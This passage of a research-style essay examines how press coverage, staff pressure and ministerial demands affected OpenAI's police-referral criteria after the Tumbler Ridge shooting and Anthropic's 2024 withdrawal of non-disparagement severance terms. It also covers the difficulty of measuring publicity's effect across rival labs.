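The date of the Journal's story is slightly uncertain. Osman (2026), in *AI minister summons OpenAI safety team to Ottawa after Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, credits the Journal with reporting the news first. But *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), a law journal article, cites a version stamped 12:04 Eastern time on 21 February, and Bloomberg had published a story the evening before, so the stamp probably records an update. A few hours don't matter here, but they could in a dispute over whether a lab acted before or after a story.

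### Which measures the letter dated

O'Leary wrote that "several months ago" OpenAI had worked with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts to refine its criteria for referrals. She also wrote that OpenAI had made the criteria more flexible, because someone planning violence might never mention the target, means and timing to ChatGPT. She said that under the new criteria OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June.

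Global News took this to mean that OpenAI had changed the criteria several months earlier. That is the natural reading, but strictly the phrase gives a date only for the work with experts, not for the change in criteria. Elsewhere in the letter O'Leary mentioned changes to the referral protocol "over the past several months", a period that runs up to the day she wrote. OpenAI could therefore have loosened the criteria in October, or consulted the experts in October and loosened the criteria in the week after the shooting.

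The table sorts the measures by how O’Leary dated them. The last column gives anything relevant that OpenAI had said in August 2025.

| Measure | Date given in the letter | In August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting experts on the referral criteria | "Several months ago" | OpenAI was consulting physicians, mainly about users in distress |
| More flexible criteria | "Over the past several months", at best | Not mentioned |
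| Strengthening the criteria further with Canadian experts, and being more open about referrals | Promised after the meeting | Not mentioned |
| Direct contacts with Canadian police | Promised after the meeting, at the ministers' request | Not mentioned |
| Sending users in distress to local services | Promised after the meeting | Begun in the US and Europe, with plans to expand |
| Better detection of banned users who come back | Promised after the meeting | Not mentioned |
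| Periodic checks on the thresholds for automated detection of violence | Promised after the meeting | Not mentioned |

One of the promises was partly old, because OpenAI had written six months before the meeting that it planned to extend local crisis resources to other global markets. The ministers didn't give OpenAI the idea, though they may have brought the Canadian version forward.

Global News asked OpenAI exactly when it had changed its criteria, but had no answer when it published. OpenAI had also failed to answer similar questions the day before, despite several requests. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) described the flexible criteria in nearly the same words as the letter, again without a date. No date seems to have become public by early December 2026. The Next Web (2026) wrote in April that OpenAI "has since lowered its reporting threshold",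 which suggests that the change came after the failure became known.

OpenAI's August 2025 statement is compatible with either the strict old criteria or the looser new ones. It said OpenAI might refer cases involving an "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", which sounds like the old standard, but OpenAI was still writing about "imminent and credible risk" in April 2026, when the looser criteria were certainly in force. OpenAI apparently kept the general standard and changed how its staff decide whether a case meets it.

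OpenAI's silence about when it changed its rules counts slightly against an early date. If it had changed them in the autumn, it would have had a good reason to say so in February, since that would show it had acted before anyone died. But if it had adopted criteria in October that covered the June account, it would also have had to explain why it didn't recheck the accounts it had already banned. With lawsuits likely, its lawyers may have preferred not to give the month.

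### Staff, earlier publicity and the shooting

If OpenAI loosened the criteria before 10 February, then neither the shooting, nor the Journal's report, nor the ministers can have caused the change. That leaves pressure from staff, earlier publicity about other harms, and OpenAI's own judgement as possible causes.

The staff who wanted to call the police about this account were overruled, but they may have later persuaded OpenAI to change the rule. The new criteria remove the obstacle that had stopped the referral, which is modest evidence that somebody had the June case in mind, since the shooting would also have given OpenAI reason to make the same change. If the staff did bring about the change, private pressure failed in June and succeeded some months later, and the public would probably have heard of neither without the massacre.

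The publicity over suicides that Axios described in September 2025 also included stories about ChatGPT encouraging murder. That publicity could explain why OpenAI consulted mental health experts. It does less to explain a looser rule on calling the police, because most of the attention was on people who had harmed themselves, and OpenAI was at the time declining to report those users to protect their privacy.

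Staff proposals and publicity may both have contributed, as they seem to have done with a smaller feature. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a study published in March 2025 was the source of an idea OpenAI's safety researchers had, to encourage people in marathon sessions with ChatGPT to take a break. Some colleagues thought the study was too small, and nothing came of the suggestion until months later, after reports of how severe the effects could be. ChatGPT had the reminders by 26 August. If the referral criteria came about in a similar way, the idea came from staff and was adopted because of trouble elsewhere.

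If OpenAI loosened the criteria after 10 February, the shooting is the obvious candidate for the cause. For about ten days, OpenAI knew that it had banned the killer's account and the public did not. That period separates the effect of the shooting from the effect of the news coverage of the ban. OpenAI contacted the police during this time, but it isn't known to have promised any changes. Its officials also met a representative of the British Columbia government the day after the shooting, at a meeting already arranged to discuss opening a Canadian office.

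However, the gap doesn't give a clean comparison. Ten days is a short time to rewrite a policy, and a company might reasonably stay quiet during a murder investigation. OpenAI could also expect exposure as soon as it recognised the name, since about a dozen employees knew of the argument. Anything it did privately in those ten days might have been a response to the deaths, the expected headlines or both.

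### The press and the ministers

The measures promised after the meeting are easier to explain. The Journal published its story at the end of one week. Solomon summoned OpenAI the following Monday, the ministers met its representatives on Tuesday, and O'Leary wrote on Thursday. She referred to that week's conversation and attributed the contacts with Canadian police to the ministers' request. The ministers probably would not have called that meeting when they did without the news story.

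But OpenAI was answering the ministers, who could do more than embarrass it. The Logic reported that the federal government was threatening legislation unless OpenAI made changes. On the Wednesday, Solomon said he would let the company explain what it was doing before ministers turned to legislation. As with the campaign for political prisoners that Myrick and Weinstein studied, publicity got officials to act, and the officials then asked for specific things in private. If the government had taken no interest, the same story might have produced little more than an apology.

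The two-day gap between the meeting and the letter doesn't suggest that work began before the meeting, because O'Leary was mostly making promises. The dates when OpenAI kept them would be more informative.

After the video call, Solomon said that Altman had agreed to set up direct contact with the police and send users in distress to local services. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* pointed out that these commitments closely mirrored the letter. But in April, *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (Karadeglija, 2026) described only the March meeting and then listed the commitments among the results of Solomon's talks with the company. Someone who read only that article would credit the call for promises OpenAI had put in writing six days before it.

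Solomon said that Altman made a new commitment on the call, agreeing to apply the new standards to cases OpenAI had flagged in the past and to report any that met them. OpenAI's spokesperson did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit. If the review took place, the dates of the cases it covered could show when the criteria changed. For example, if OpenAI loosened the criteria in October, its staff would already have judged all later cases by the new criteria, and the review would need to cover only earlier ones.

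Publicity and political pressure can also push a lab towards a worse rule. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that low, mandatory standards for reporting chatbot conversations could harm privacy. He compared them to asking Google to monitor and report on people's emails. The staff's request in June 2025 was therefore fairly hard to grant. Referring one frightening account to the police was easy, but a rule loose enough to catch it might also lead the police to visit people who were writing crime novels.

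### What the lawsuits could date

Seven families sued OpenAI in April 2026. Bond (2026) reported in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that people who had been at the school filed another 30 complaints on 2 September. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI's investigators judged the conversations a credible threat and recommended telling the police. The newer complaints add that Chris Lehane's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the investigators. One complaint alleges "on information and belief" that Lehane or someone under him made the decision. Lawyers use this phrase for things their clients believe but can't yet prove.

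OpenAI's Jason Kwon denied this, telling Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision. He said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that public relations played no part. British Columbia's government filed its own suit in September, alleging that company leaders had refused the review team's advice. No court had tested the allegations when Weichel (2026) reported the filing in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*.

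The dispute over who decided affects how to interpret the later change. If Kwon is right, the managers applied a threshold and the account fell below it, so a looser threshold is the natural remedy. If the plaintiffs are right, new criteria might have made little difference, because the old criteria weren't the real reason for the refusal. Fear of publicity would also have worked against the staff. Jay Edelson, the families' lead lawyer, says Lehane thinks about the political and public relations fallout "if this becomes public". A lab worried about that might prefer to ban a dangerous user quietly, since calling the police creates a record that could become public.

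The plaintiffs also dispute the letter's claim about an existing safeguard. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI already had a system for catching banned users who came back, but that it had missed Van Rootselaar's second account. The lawsuits, as Futurism quotes them, allege that such safeguards "did not exist" and that OpenAI's own instructions told banned users how to open a new account. If that is true, OpenAI was promising to build a system from scratch, which would be a larger concession than improving an existing one.

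The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on 3 December a federal judge in California ordered the chat logs to be released on 8 December. The order excludes conversations about weapons and explosives for now. Once public, the logs may help outsiders judge whether the account met the old threshold, and so whether the staff were asking OpenAI to apply its rules or make an exception, but they can't show when the rules changed.

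For that, outsiders would need dated versions of the instructions OpenAI gave its reviewers, or its contracts with the experts it consulted. Monthly totals of referrals to the police would also help. If referrals tripled in November while the number of flagged accounts stayed level, OpenAI probably changed its criteria around then. O'Leary promised transparency about referrals, which could include these totals, but she didn't say what OpenAI would publish.

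OpenAI has resisted some requests for documents. When British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered it to produce records related to the shooting, OpenAI asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). It has also asked a California court to dismiss dozens of the claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia.

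The Canadian AI Safety Institute might get the records sooner, but Solomon has given conflicting accounts of its access. On 10 April 2026 he said the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols". On 30 April he said the process wasn't finished. According to Lethbridge News Now's *Ottawa will wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge before regulating* (2026), the institute was still working out "exactly what they're going to get from OpenAI". The later statement deserves more weight because he was taking back a claim that had made him look effective.

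Even a reviewer who read all the protocols in force in April 2026 might not learn whether OpenAI wrote them in October or February. The institute would also have to ask for the earlier versions and include the dates in its report.

### Anthropic's severance terms

Anthropic used to offer some departing employees severance agreements that forbade them to criticise the company and, in at least some cases, to reveal that the agreement existed. The terms were milder than those in OpenAI's exit agreements. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company had never tied them to vested equity, so nobody risked losing what they had already earned. He said the ban on criticism was a default term in severance agreements and appeared in some employment contracts outside the United States.

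On 17 May 2024, Vox exposed OpenAI's agreements that banned criticism, and OpenAI dropped the ban on 22 May. A forum post later accused Anthropic of using secret agreements of this kind. McCandlish replied that Anthropic had been removing such terms from its standard agreements since 1 June, some weeks before the post appeared.

If the date is right, the post can't have caused the change to the standard agreements unless Anthropic anticipated the post. It may have anticipated some publicity, because once Vox had published, anyone at Anthropic who knew the company's severance terms could imagine a similar story about them.

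The evidence for 1 June is McCandlish's word, given after the accusation. The day was a Saturday, so it may be a rounded date or the formal start of a new policy. One good reason to believe him is that a company inventing a date to look virtuous would have done better to pick one before the OpenAI scandal. The date he gave counters the charge that Anthropic acted only when it was caught, but Anthropic could still be accused of acting only when OpenAI was.

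That second charge is probably correct. If a company would drop a clause like this unprompted about once in five years, the chance of its starting in any particular fortnight is about 0.8%. If a scandal over the same kind of clause at a rival raises that chance to 20%, the probability that the scandal was necessary for a start by 1 June is (0.2 − 0.008) ÷ 0.2, or 0.96. Even if the scandal raised the chance to only 4%, that probability would be 0.8. These figures are guesses, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them, because companies rarely rewrite this sort of term. Over five years Anthropic might well have dropped the clause anyway, in which case the scandal only brought the change forward.

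Changing the standard agreements did nothing for people who had already signed. Anthropic is not known to have told them anything in June. McCandlish said only in his reply to the post that they were free to reveal that they had signed, and that Anthropic would not enforce the ban against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns. He regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about secrecy. Former staff who had signed or seen one replied that the secrecy was explicit, and the company then said it wasn't denying that it had offered confidential agreements.

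Neel Nanda, who had left Anthropic in 2022 after six months, was bound by one of these agreements. He had accepted a cash payment, and the agreement required both sides to keep its existence secret. After the discussion began, he asked Anthropic to release him, and it released him from both the secrecy requirement and the ban on criticism. This went further than the exception for safety concerns that McCandlish had announced.

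Without the post, these concessions probably would not have come when they did. Anthropic had been free to contact former staff since the start of June, and OpenAI had already shown how to do it. When Nanda left, Anthropic paid for a lawyer to help him negotiate, and he got some terms changed but didn't challenge the ban or the secrecy. The first time he is known to have asked for his release, he got it, so his case doesn't show a lab refusing a private request and then granting it after publicity. A log of requests would record a private success, although he asked while people were publicly criticising Anthropic over the same clause.

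Nanda was still bound by the agreement when he signed the June 2024 open letter and wrote that he had nothing to warn about. After his release, he said he had nothing very disparaging to say and would consider going back. He also said he worried about Anthropic's willingness to build more capable models and intensify the race between labs.

The Effective Altruism Forum post that accused Anthropic of backing off only after criticism of OpenAI was therefore roughly right about the standard agreements. It left out the releases, where criticism of Anthropic itself seems to have mattered more.

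### When one lab's scandal moves another

A scandal at one lab can affect another in several ways. Employees at the second lab read the story and ask to see their own contracts. Job candidates with two offers compare the terms, and reporters start calling the former staff of every competitor. The second lab's lawyers may notice that both labs' contracts started from much the same standard clauses. Its leaders may enjoy looking better than a rival in trouble, which they can do only if their own contracts are clean. McCandlish began his reply with the difference over vested equity.

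This makes it hard to use one lab as a comparison for another. Suppose researchers measured the effect of the Vox story by comparing OpenAI, which it exposed, with Anthropic, which it didn't mention. The publicity also reached Anthropic, by way of OpenAI, and both companies dropped their bans on criticism within about two weeks. Researchers who assumed that Anthropic had been unaffected by the story might conclude that publicity made no difference.

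Statisticians call this problem interference. Suppose a story raises the chance of a change from 0.1 to 0.8 at the exposed lab, and from 0.1 to 0.5 at its rival. Comparing the two labs afterwards gives a difference of 0.3, although the true effect on the exposed lab is 0.7. The story also adds 0.4 at the rival, so in total it produces 1.1 extra changes on average. A campaign group that counted only changes at the lab it had criticised would miss more than a third of its effect.

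The comparison can also overstate the effect. A rival that watches OpenAI suffer might hide its contracts better and become less likely to change them. If the rival's chance of changing them fell from 0.1 to 0.05, the comparison would give 0.75, slightly more than the true effect.

Researchers could instead compare Anthropic with companies too remote to be affected by OpenAI's scandal, such as start-ups in other industries that use similar severance terms. If hardly any of them dropped the ban on criticism in June 2024, that would support the view that Anthropic was responding to the scandal and not to a wider change in employment law or fashion. But those companies would be less like Anthropic in other ways. Anthropic's staff talk publicly about the dangers of AI and expect to be allowed to, so even without the scandal, the company might have reconsidered the clause sooner than a maker of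 accounting software would.

The same problem would affect an experiment that published private requests on random dates. Publishing one lab's refusal after 30 days might lead a second lab to grant a similar request that was supposed to stay private for a year. The early and late groups would then look more alike than they should, and publicity would seem less effective than it is. The researchers could reduce the problem by giving every request on the same subject the same publication date at all the labs, but a hundred requests about a dozen subjects would then count as little more than a dozen independent comparisons.
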